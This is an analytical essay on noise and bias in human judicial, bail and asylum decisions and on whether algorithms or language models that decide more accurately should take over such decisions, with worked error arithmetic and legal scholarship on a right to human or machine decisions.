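# Delegating human decisions to machines that decide with less noise and less bias

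## Noise, bias and the argument for letting machines decide

Governments and companies make a very large number of decisions about individual people. Officials decide who goes free before trial, who receives a benefit, who may stay in a country as a refugee and how long a convicted person spends in prison. Banks decide who gets a loan. Until recently, people made nearly all of these decisions. Computer systems now do some of this work, and may do parts of it with fewer mistakes than the people they replace. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what follows from this. Some think the state owes people the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, while others think humans should keep making certain decisions even if that makes the decisions somewhat less accurate.

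Doubts about human judgment start from the observation that judges given the same case can decide it differently. In the spring of 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested this by sentencing defendants from identical written reports. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) published the results in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. For one case in the extortion and racketeering category, the median sentence was 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The most lenient judge gave 3 years, and the harshest gave 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more, and twelve gave 8 years or less. Parole would have narrowed the gap in time served, but the defendant would still have become eligible for it after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months, depending on the judge.

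### The terms of the dispute

A decision here means settling on one of several possible outcomes for a particular case. An order to keep a defendant in jail is a decision, but a forecast that the defendant will commit another crime is not yet one.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether the judgments come from different people or from one person at different times. Bias is an average error in one direction. Judges whose sentences are on average a year too long have a bias towards severity, even if none of them bears anyone ill will. In everyday speech, "bias" also means the unequal treatment of groups, which is called discriminatory bias here. If a court's sentences are a year too long for one group and a year too short for another group of the same size, its average error is zero but its discriminatory bias is large.

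The definition of noise as "unwanted" variation comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. A review of the book, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this definition puts off the question of which variation is undesirable. It also asks why the lenient judge should count as the noisy one when a lenient and an average judge differ. The second objection has a simple answer, because noise is a property of a set of judgments, not of any one judge. The first is harder to answer when two judges differ because the law leaves room for both views, since anyone who calls that difference noise has to explain why it is a defect.

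A machine decision is one that a computer system makes about a particular case and that takes effect without a person judging the case first. Delegating a decision means giving another agent or system the power to make it. A benefits office has delegated if its software stops a payment before any official opens the file, whereas a judge who reads a computer's risk score and then makes up her own mind has only used a tool.

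### How bias and noise add up

Bias and noise both produce error, and a standard formula in statistics gives their shares:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise squared is their variance. If the correct sentence is 5 years and five judges give 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8, their average is 6 and the bias is 1 year. The judgments differ from their average by −3, −1, 0, 2 and 2, and the average of the squares of these differences is the variance, 3.6. The errors, measured from the correct 5 years, are −2, 0, 1, 3 and 3, and their squares average 4.6. This equals the bias squared, 1, plus the noise squared, 3.6, as in the formula.

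Mean squared error always equals bias squared plus noise squared, because each judge's error is the group's average error plus the difference between the judge's error and that average. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because differences from an average sum to zero.

Three imaginary machines can now take the judges' place.

| Who decides | Sentence in years | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
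|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges | 3, 5, 6, 8, 8 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Steady machine | always 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Harsh machine | always 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Erratic machine | 2 or 8, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The steady machine has more bias than the judges but makes less than half their error. The harsh machine is just as consistent and makes almost twice their error. The erratic machine has no bias and does equally badly. So "less noisy", "less biased" and "more accurate" are different claims, and each needs its own evidence. In this example, a perfectly consistent machine beats the judges as long as its fixed sentence is within about 2.1 years (roughly the square root of 4.6) of the correct one.

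The same arithmetic covers decisions with only two outcomes. Granting an asylum claim can be scored as 1 and refusing it as 0. If a claim deserves to succeed and six judges in ten would grant it, the bias is −0.4 and the variance is 0.24. The mean squared error is then 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4, which is the share of judges who would get the case wrong.

The choice to square the errors makes one four-year mistake count as much as sixteen one-year mistakes, and it treats a year too many in prison as no worse than a year too few. Many people would say the extra year is worse, and a measure that gave more weight to undeserved imprisonment could rank the machines differently.

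Researchers need to know the correct answer to measure bias, but they can measure noise just by comparing people's answers to the same question. Since bias squared cannot be negative, the formula implies that the total error is at least as large as the part due to noise, whatever the correct answer is.

### How much human judges vary

Judges can differ in their average severity, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call level noise. They can also differ in how they weigh the features of a case, which is pattern noise. For example, one judge may be hard on fraud and mild on robbery while a colleague does the reverse. Occasion noise occurs when a single judge treats the same file differently on different days, for reasons such as mood or weather.

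Partridge and Eldridge found little level noise, the kind described by the popular picture of "hanging" judges and soft ones. They ranked the fifty judges by severity in each of thirteen cases and averaged the ranks. Twenty-nine judges had averages within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten mildest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and only one consistently lenient. Long service on the bench made no visible difference to how much judges disagreed. In 16 of the 20 cases that Partridge and Eldridge chose to represent the courts' ordinary business, the judges disagreed even on whether the defendant should go to prison.

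The judges sentenced these defendants only on paper, and they may take less care when nobody goes to jail. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might have slightly exaggerated the disagreement. They also pointed to an effect in the other direction, because in real life different probation officers write the reports, and the experiment removed that source of variation.

A larger experiment followed five years later. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, drew on interviews of about ninety minutes each with 264 federal judges in the autumn of 1979. Every judge sentenced the same sixteen invented offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. Each description gave seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the researchers varied these systematically to separate the effect of each. Their main analysis covers 208 of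 the judges. The facts of the case accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' average severity for 21 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent came from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depended on another.

Most of that last share was pattern noise. Interactions between individual judges and particular features of the case made up 22.8 per cent of the total variance, with the type of offence alone making up 11.7. Some judges thought fraud much more serious, relative to robbery, than others did. Chance could hardly have produced such a large interaction with offence type, because sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons, and random scatter would have spread the 34 per cent across them at a little over 2 per cent each. The smaller interactions, with the offender's age or role, are no bigger than that and may well be scatter.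 Level noise and the judge-by-feature interactions together account for about 44 per cent of the variance, almost as much as all the facts of the case.

Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges what each sentence was for. A majority named the same aim in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation tended to give the shortest. The judges named their aims after passing sentence, so the aims may partly be rationalisations. Still, when two judges disagree about the purpose of punishment, it is harder to call the difference between their sentences an error, because they are trying to achieve different things.

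Neither experiment measured occasion noise, because no judge sentenced the same file twice. Clancy and colleagues noted that their figures therefore probably understate the disparity. They also warned against reading the percentages as measurements of real courtrooms, where judges know more than seven facts about a case.

For real decisions with serious stakes, the best-known evidence comes from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed some 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. No two applicants have the same story, so the study could not compare judgments of identical cases. But within one courthouse a largely automatic process assigns new cases to judges at random, so over many cases each judge should see much the same mixture of strong and weak claims. The study therefore compared judges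 in the same courthouse who were hearing applicants of the same nationality. In Miami one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombians and another to 88 per cent. In Los Angeles one judge granted 9 per cent of 117 Chinese claims and another 81 per cent of 118. With this many cases, chance differences in the claims assigned might shift a judge's rate by several percentage points, but they could not explain a gap of seventy.

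A gap in grant rates also shows only the minimum disagreement between two judges. If the two Miami judges had heard the same Colombian claims, they would have disagreed on at least 83 out of every hundred, and even two judges with identical rates could grant asylum to different people. Some of the variation was associated with characteristics of the judge that have no bearing on any claim. Female immigration judges granted asylum in 53.8 per cent of cases and male judges in 37.3 per cent, and the difference persisted after controlling for the judges' earlier careers. Among asylum officers, who hear many claims at an earlier stage, men granted asylum slightly more often than women, which counts against any simple theory about gender.

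Ramji-Nogales and colleagues write that a judge with an unusual grant rate may be the one who is deciding fairly while the rest of the court is not. Their data show enough noise to guarantee many wrong outcomes if each claim has one right answer. They do not show whether the court as a whole grants too many claims or too few.

Both sentencing experiments came before Congress introduced sentencing guidelines for federal judges in the 1980s, but differences between judges have outlasted that reform. *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, covered more than 370,000 federal criminal cases from the fiscal years 2007 to 2011. It found that judges in the same courthouse could differ widely in their typical sentences for similar crimes. Comparing similar cases is less controlled than giving judges an identical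 file, so this evidence is weaker case by case, though it concerns real prisoners. The centre titled a later analysis of asylum cases *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*.

### The better-decision argument

If human judgment is this noisy, a machine that erred less would seem to have a strong claim to the job. Spelled out, the better-decision argument has four premises:

1. The right test of a way of deciding is how close its outcomes come to the correct ones.
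2. By that test, the machine's total error is smaller than that of the people it would replace.
3. No other consideration outweighs this advantage.
4. The law permits the transfer.

These premises imply that the machine should decide. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject at least one premise, and the objections to each premise are of quite different kinds.

Judging how close a decision comes to the correct outcome requires a decision standard, which is a rule or goal that determines what counts as correct. A legislature might set one for bail, such as releasing everyone who will appear for trial and commit no crime in the meantime. The judges in the 1979 interviews had no common standard for the length of a prison term. The claim about total error has to be tested by measuring each system. The noise of human judges supports only half of that claim, because a machine can be consistent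 and still badly wrong, as the harsh machine was. Machines are not automatically consistent either. The reviewer of *Noise* argues that the book treats systems that derive their rules from examples as if they were conventional programs, whose rules a programmer has written. Two offices that train systems on different records may well end up with machines that disagree about the same applicant.

The claim that nothing outweighs accuracy is a moral one. It means that giving people reasons, a hearing, mercy or a person who is responsible for the decision is never worth making more mistakes. Whether the law lets machines make these decisions varies from place to place, and European data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

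Several legal scholars defend all or large parts of the argument, and some draw stronger conclusions than others. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the White House from 2009 to 2012, holds one of the milder versions. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can counteract the mental shortcuts that bias human officials. He is more reserved about bias, hence the subtitle "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", because an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data, or the outcome it has to predict, already reflect discrimination. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein recommends ordinary cost-benefit tests for choosing where to use algorithms. On this view, an agency may delegate decisions that pass these tests, but nobody gains a right to have an algorithm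 decide.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, reach a similar position by treating human judgment as another kind of algorithm, with known defects. They want officials to ask, case by case, whether a digital system would demonstrably improve on present practice. Andrew Keane Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that people resist such systems because they tolerate large risks from other people and almost none from machines. They therefore reject systems for having flaws when they should ask whether the current method has worse ones. This is a good reply to people who demand perfection from a machine, but it doesn't answer those who accept that the machine errs less and care about something else as well.

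Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) answers that objector directly. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand that the state itself act on reasons and look at each person individually, and wider social effects such as the concentration of power. Huq concludes that none of them supports such a right, partly because human and machine decisions differ more in when people are involved than in whether they are. Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Huq uses "well-calibrated" to describe a system that does not rest on flawed training data, meets the industry's common standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical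 sense, in which a forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs.

Huq limits this right to areas that suit machines, where there are many similar decisions, plenty of past data and an outcome that a system can predict. Decisions with an ethical or otherwise normative element are excluded. The right would cover a forecast of reoffending that a judge consults at sentencing, but apparently not the choice between 3 and 20 years in prison for an extortionist, which depends on what punishment is for. Some of the most striking evidence of human noise therefore comes from a kind of decision that Huq would not hand over to machines.

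Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, restates Huq's conclusion more boldly in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay for The Regulatory Review. He reads Huq as proposing a right to better decisions, "whether by humans or by machines". His version applies to both human and machine decisions, whereas Huq's right concerns the quality of a machine already in use. Coglianese also predicts that, in some areas, calls for a human decision may one day give way to calls for a moral or legal right to a machine decision.

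In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever a system outperforms people. Lobel expects that the law will in some circumstances have to prohibit human intervention. The proposal starts from a puzzle about recent legislation. Lawmakers insist more firmly on a human in the loop as the stakes of a decision rise, although higher stakes also make avoidable errors more harmful. There is a precedent for requiring automation in aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

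A duty to automate is harder to justify than a permission to automate. People do not have a right to a procedure just because it is more accurate than another; an asylum applicant in Miami could not insist on the most accurate judge in the building. Lobel looks for a justification in existing law: the duty of care, safety rules that follow the state of the art, and the constitutional values of equal treatment and effective government. Those doctrines are easiest to apply where everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, as they do for aircraft collisions but not for asylum rulings or prison sentences.

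## What it means for a machine to decide better, and the evidence that some do

A program that decides which defendants to release before trial might prevent more missed court dates than judges do but also keep more harmless people in jail. Whether its decisions are better depends on what they are meant to achieve. A machine is functionally superior if its total error, measured against a stated decision standard, is smaller than that of the people it would replace. The comparison is with the decisions those people actually make, not with those of an ideal judge. A machine may therefore be functionally superior in one court but not in another, or superior to judges who sit alone but not to a panel of three.

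### Predicting, applying rules and evaluating

Some decisions depend on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will come back to court. Later events show whether the prediction was right, at least if the court releases the defendant. Other decisions depend on applying a rule, such as the rule for which state's law governs a car accident. The correct answer is the one the rule gives for the facts, and lawyers can check it without waiting for later events.

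Evaluation is the hardest to score. No later event reveals what sentence a robber deserved, and the law usually fixes only a range. The correct sentence could be the one that best serves an aim set by the legislature, the one most experienced judges would choose, or the one a fair-minded person would reach after long reflection, and these may all differ. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, and Hideyuki Matsumi, a researcher in Brussels, accept that a guilty verdict can be correct or incorrect, but deny that a "cosmic answer key" contains the right length for a sentence.

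Most real decisions mix these tasks. A bail judge has to predict what the defendant will do and evaluate how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted. Rules often contain evaluative words such as "reasonable". *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) goes further and argues that applying legal terms is always normative, so a judge who asks a language model what a statute's words ordinarily mean is still making a normative choice. The argument is convincing for contested terms but much less so for a filing deadline.

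### Predicting who will return to court

The classic evidence on prediction comes from bail decisions. New York law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of all arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They set aside about 203,000 of these cases for a final check. Of the other 554,689, they used a random 80 per cent to build their program and the rest to test it.

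The program combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The program uses the defendant's current charge, criminal record (including missed court dates) and age, but not race, to estimate the probability that the defendant will fail to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their widely quoted reductions in crime in New York are reductions in missed court dates.

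Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. Among the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, judges still released almost half, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. These figures alone do not prove a mistake, because judges might have known the risk and accepted it out of reluctance to jail anyone. A researcher also cannot simply compare the program's errors with the judges', since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes the data contain.

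Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to avoid guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next fifth jailed an extra 6.6 per cent of all defendants and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. The researchers then took the people whom the lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release was on record, and let the program choose which of them to jail, riskiest first. The program matched the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates by jailing only an extra 2.8 per cent of all defendants. When it jailed the full 6.6 per cent, missed court dates fell by 20.1 per cent.

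The method assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the files leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by using the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. The predictions were accurate, which they would not have been if the lenient judges were better at spotting these risks.

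On average across the four stricter groups, the program matched the judges' results with 48.2 per cent as many extra detentions, meaning those that strict judges add to the detentions lenient judges order. In a lecture published as the Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, Sunstein applies the figure to all detentions and concludes that strict judges could jail 48.2 per cent as many people as they do now. The possible reduction is a good deal smaller than that, because the figure covers only the extra detentions.

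Replacing the judges altogether would also mean freeing some people they had jailed. To simulate this, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could keep missed dates constant and cut the share of defendants jailed from 26.4 to about 15.3 per cent, a fall of roughly 42 per cent.

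The assumption may overstate the program's advantage. Suppose judges notice gang tattoos, which the files do not record, and rightly jail every young man who has one. The released young men would then be safer than the jailed ones, and the simulation would underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones. So Kleinberg and colleagues also tried an extreme case, assuming that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. They still found that the program could achieve 14.4 per cent fewer missed court dates or 18.5 per cent fewer people in jail. The underlying rates they report imply reductions of only about 7.5 and 11 per cent, so one set of figures must be wrong, but the program does better than the judges on either set.

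Even for a pure prediction task, the size of the program's advantage depends on which outcome it learns to predict. The table shows the changes at the judges' release rate.

| Outcome the program learns to predict | Missed court dates | Rearrests | Arrests for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% | −11.1% | −13.3% |
| Rearrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −40.9% |
| Arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −57.3% |

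Each version does better than the judges on every outcome listed, which is a stronger result than improving one outcome at the expense of another. But the version that prevents the most violence hardly reduces missed court dates, the only outcome that counts under New York law. Even with more data, someone would still have to choose between the versions.

The program reduced racial disparity in jailing only when Kleinberg and colleagues required it to. Black defendants made up 48.8 per cent of the cases and 57.3 per cent of the people whom judges jailed. When the program ranked everyone together by risk, the Black share of those jailed rose to 59.8 per cent, while the Hispanic share fell slightly. When Kleinberg and colleagues instead ranked defendants within each racial group and required equal release rates for all groups, the Black share fell to 48.8 per cent. Missed court dates still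 fell by 23 per cent, less than two percentage points short of the reduction without that rule. But applying the rule requires data on each defendant's race, and American courts are suspicious of official decisions that take race into account.

The judges that machines would replace are not neutral either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the near-random assignment of New York judges to cases to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group, including defendants who were not released. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the release decisions rather than to differences in risk.

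To find out why judges did worse, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second program that predicted whether a judge would release a defendant. It used only the file and had no data on how any defendant behaved. Jailing defendants in order, starting with those it rated least likely to be released, gave better results than the real judges achieved, with about half the improvement the first program gave. A program that imitates many judges might do better just because it averages out their differences, so the researchers also built imitations of single judges with large caseloads. These also did better than the real judges. Whatever judges were reacting to beyond the file, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood, made their predictions worse on average, which is direct evidence that noise did harm.

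Judges also shared a bias. In his lecture, Sunstein points out that they gave too much weight to the current charge, treating risky defendants as safe when the charge was minor and safe defendants as risky when it was serious. He also reports that two members of the team, Ludwig and Mullainathan, later found that judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed in their police photographs.

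The program is not very accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, it assigns the higher risk to the first about 71 per cent of the time. It can still beat the judges because they were worse, but it has done so only in a simulation, and the estimates assume that every judge would follow its advice. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that algorithms should make bail decisions.

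Repeating the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties gave smaller but similar gains: 18.8 per cent less crime, this time including rearrests, or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail. Research on reoffending also favours algorithms, although Dressel and Farid had found that untrained people predicted it as well as statistical tools did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap widened when people did not learn straight after each guess whether they had been right, which is a more realistic test because judges rarely get such prompt feedback.

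### Applying the law

Because language models read and write ordinary text, they can also be compared with judges on legal questions. The first such comparison by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago reused an older experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They independently varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Legally, only the precedent should have mattered, but it had no detectable effect on the judges, while the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, so they were not openly defending sympathy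 as a ground for the decision.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same materials as the human judges. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. They tried various instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. Its decisions most resembled those of the law students in the same experiment. If the standard is fidelity to the law, the model did better than the judges. However, only about fifteen judges saw each defendant, so the exact size of sympathy's effect on the judges is uncertain.

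For their second experiment, the two researchers used a case with a clearer answer. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a road accident with links to more than one state. The judges had to work out which state's law applied, and in some versions that law capped the damages. The experiment's eight versions varied the applicable law, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to use a fixed rule or an open-ended standard to choose between the states' laws. A fixed rule might point to the place of the accident, and a standard might ask which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute.

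GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, gave the legally correct answer in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. An error here means a departure from the law, as it did in the original experiment. Posner and Saran concede that such a departure need not be lawless. An open-ended standard gives judges discretion, and a judge who uses it may reach a defensible result that is scored as wrong. Discretion is a weaker explanation for the judges' errors under the fixed rule, where they did not do significantly better than under the standard.

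Much of the error behind the judges' 52 per cent may have been bias towards compensation rather than noise. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If half the versions call for a cap and half do not, a judge who always awards full compensation will be right half the time. Some judges may have thought the cap unjust and declined to apply it. The judges did not, however, favour the more sympathetic party, so sympathy does not always sway human judges as it did in the war crimes case.

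The perfect score came from eight versions of one dispute. Running a model on them many times shows that it is reliable on that dispute, not that it could handle a court's whole caseload. The original experiment had also been public for years before GPT-5 appeared, so the model's training data may have included a description of it. Still, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the models' work on this problem as free of mistakes, while some judges got both facts and law wrong. Errors of fact cannot be defended as discretion. For questions with a settled legal answer, these results are good evidence of functional superiority on the cases tested, even though Posner doubts that strict formalism makes a better judge.

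### Sentencing without an answer key

Sentencing has no such agreed answers, so researchers have used the average of judges' sentences as a substitute. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), published in *Justice Quarterly*, compares 123 retired judges with models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. All of them sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the models no examples, a few worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences typically were. The researchers infer that properly instructed models can sentence more accurately than people.

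The first result shows less noise. The inference to accuracy needs another step. Let *b* be the distance from the correct sentence to the judges' average, and *d* the distance from the judges' average to the machine's average, counting harsher as positive. Then:

judges' mean squared error = b² + (judges' noise)²

machine's mean squared error = (b + d)² + (machine's noise)²

The machine does better only if 2bd + d² + (machine's noise)² is less than (judges' noise)², where *b* is the judges' average error and *d* is the average difference between the machine's decisions and the judges' average. Measuring both the machine and the judges against the judges' average leaves out 2bd. This makes no difference if the judges are right on average, because *b* is then zero. But if the judges are too harsh and the machine is harsher still, 2bd is positive, and leaving it out can make the machine look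 better when it is worse.

A machine's closeness to the judges' average is evidence of its accuracy only if we already have reason to think that the judges are not badly biased as a group. In the earlier example, the five judges' sentences average 6 years when the correct one is 5, and their noise squared is 3.6. A machine that always gives 7.5 years is closer to their average than the typical judge is, because its squared distance from that average is 2.25. But it is 2.5 years from the correct sentence, so its mean squared error is 6.25, against 4.6 for the judges. If the correct sentence had been 7 years, the machine's error would have been 0.25, and the judges' would still have been 4.6.

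This objection would not apply to a machine that reproduced the judges' average exactly, because it would keep their bias and remove their noise. But courts can remove some of the noise without a machine. If three judges like these decided independently and the court imposed the average of their sentences, the mean squared error would be 1 + 3.6/3, or 2.2, slightly lower than the earlier steady machine's 2.25. Panels cost more than machines, though, and in practice the judges on a panel influence one another.

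The average of several judges' sentences is also a questionable standard for the correct one when the judges punish for different purposes, as Clancy and colleagues found they do. Averaging a long term meant to keep an offender off the streets with a short one meant to rehabilitate may give a sentence that serves neither purpose well.

The largest set of machine decisions comes from Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments with short invented cases, they collected about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models showed far less noise than the people did, though their consistent answers may not have been good ones.

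Exam marking poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Consistent marking can still be unfair, for example if the marker never gives credit for an unusual but sound argument. Posner overlooks this in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* when he expects machine marking to be "more consistent and therefore fair". When a professor and a model disagree about an essay, it is often unclear which is wrong.

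### Noise and discriminatory bias in machines

Machines also have noise. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, largely accepts Sunstein's theoretical case for algorithms but argues, for two reasons, that they do not eliminate noise. The first is measurement error. If two clerks record the same applicant's income differently, even a perfectly consistent program will treat that applicant in two different ways. The second is that some systems are not deterministic. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on a second run. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that this variation is small compared with human noise, at least in short cases where everyone reads the same text. Measurement error would not show up in such experiments, because the researchers write the facts.

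Changes in the instructions matter more. Katz and Zamir's models answered differently when told to follow the law than when told to do justice, whereas asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. If a court used one fixed instruction for every case, its decisions would have very little noise, but the person who wrote the instruction would have settled many cases in advance. If each court wrote its own instruction, differences between the instructions would bring back some of the variation now found between judges.

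Different models can disagree in the same way. Suppose one court's model always gives a certain offender 5 years and another court's model always gives 9. Neither model is noisy when tested alone, but the variance across the two courts is 4, more than among the five human judges above. John Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model has become a legal judgment. Updating a model can also add noise, because two people with identical cases may receive different outcomes if one applied before the update and the other after. An office could avoid this by using a single version everywhere and retesting before each change, which is easier than persuading hundreds of judges to agree.

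The models named in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Scores for applying legal rules in the accident case are already at the maximum, so newer models would need harder tests, with disputed facts and conflicting precedents. A more capable model would not supply the standard that sentencing lacks. A new model also may not keep the low noise or the formalism of an old one.

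Discriminatory bias usually enters through the records from which a system learns. Two groups of a hundred people might each include thirty who commit an offence. If the police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a third in the second, the records will show fifteen offenders in the first and ten in the second. A program trained on these records will rate the first group as 50 per cent riskier, although both offended at the same rate. Testing it against more records of the same kind will make it look accurate. Solove and Matsumi argue that if accuracy means reflecting a society riddled with bias, an accurate system will be biased. Missed court dates are less exposed to this problem than arrests because the court itself notices who is absent, but the New York program still used past arrests as an input.

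Solove and Matsumi also argue that consistent bias is worse than inconsistent bias, because human prejudice affects fewer cases and varies from one official to the next. Measured by total error, this is wrong, because if two sets of decisions have the same average bias, the less consistent set has the larger error. But total error doesn't take into account who bears the errors. An applicant whom one prejudiced official turns away may do better with the next, while a single system used everywhere would turn the same person away each time. However, anyone with access to such a system can run thousands of test cases through it and correct what they find, which no one can do with a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues did this when they equalised release rates.

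Their broader worry is that machines push decisions towards whatever is easy to count. The evidence on bail is against them, because the unrecorded impressions available to judges made predictions worse. But Kleinberg and colleagues agree with them about sentencing, and write that it would be "foolish" to conclude from a better forecast of reoffending that a machine could improve on sentences. A sentence is supposed to reflect not only the risk of reoffending but also deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data do not measure. Language models weaken the objection somewhat, since they can read both an offender's letter of apology and a table of convictions. But a forecast cannot determine how much the apology should shorten the sentence. The risk being forecast also depends on the sentence itself, because time in prison, and any training the prisoner receives there, can change whether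 that person offends again.

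## What makes a decision a human one

The better-decision argument compares human decisions with machine decisions, so it depends on being able to tell them apart. When software stops a payment overnight, plainly no person has judged the case, but it is less clear how much a person must do to count as having judged one. An official who glances at a screen and clicks "confirm" may not have done enough.

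### Five criteria and six cases

People who call a decision human may have any of five things in mind:

- Design: a person devised the procedure that led to the outcome.
- Presence: a person acted at the moment of the case.
- Weighing: a person thought through the considerations on each side.
- Choice: a person could have decided the case differently.
- Backing: a person stands behind the result.

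Six cases help test these criteria. A speed camera catches a car, and a computer posts the fine without anyone looking at the photograph. Parliament enacts a formula for a housing benefit, and software applies it to each claimant's income. An official signs 400 machine-written refusals in an eight-hour day, one every 72 seconds. A judge reads the whole file and then adopts a ruling that a machine drafted. Another judge tosses a coin. A clerk must grant a permit to anyone who meets the ten conditions on a checklist and refuse everyone else.

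| Case | Design | Presence | Weighing | Choice | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-camera fine | yes | no | no | no | the agency |
| Benefit formula | yes | no | of the rule only | of the rule only | the minister |
| Official signing refusals | yes | yes | no | on paper | yes |
| Judge adopting a draft | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge tossing a coin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
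| Clerk with a checklist | yes | yes | of the facts only | no | the office |

People designed the procedure in all six cases, so design cannot distinguish them. People set the speed limit, wrote the formula and drew up the checklist, and even the judge with the coin picked a procedure. But choosing a rule is a different act from deciding a claim under it. The members of parliament may have argued for weeks about the income limit without knowing that a particular claimant existed.

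Presence is too broad a test of whether a decision is human. The official is present for all 400 refusals, but if she signs without reading, the applicants get exactly the outcomes that software alone would have given them. The test also excludes the benefit formula, which elected representatives debated and voted on in public, and which many would consider as human as any decision a government makes.

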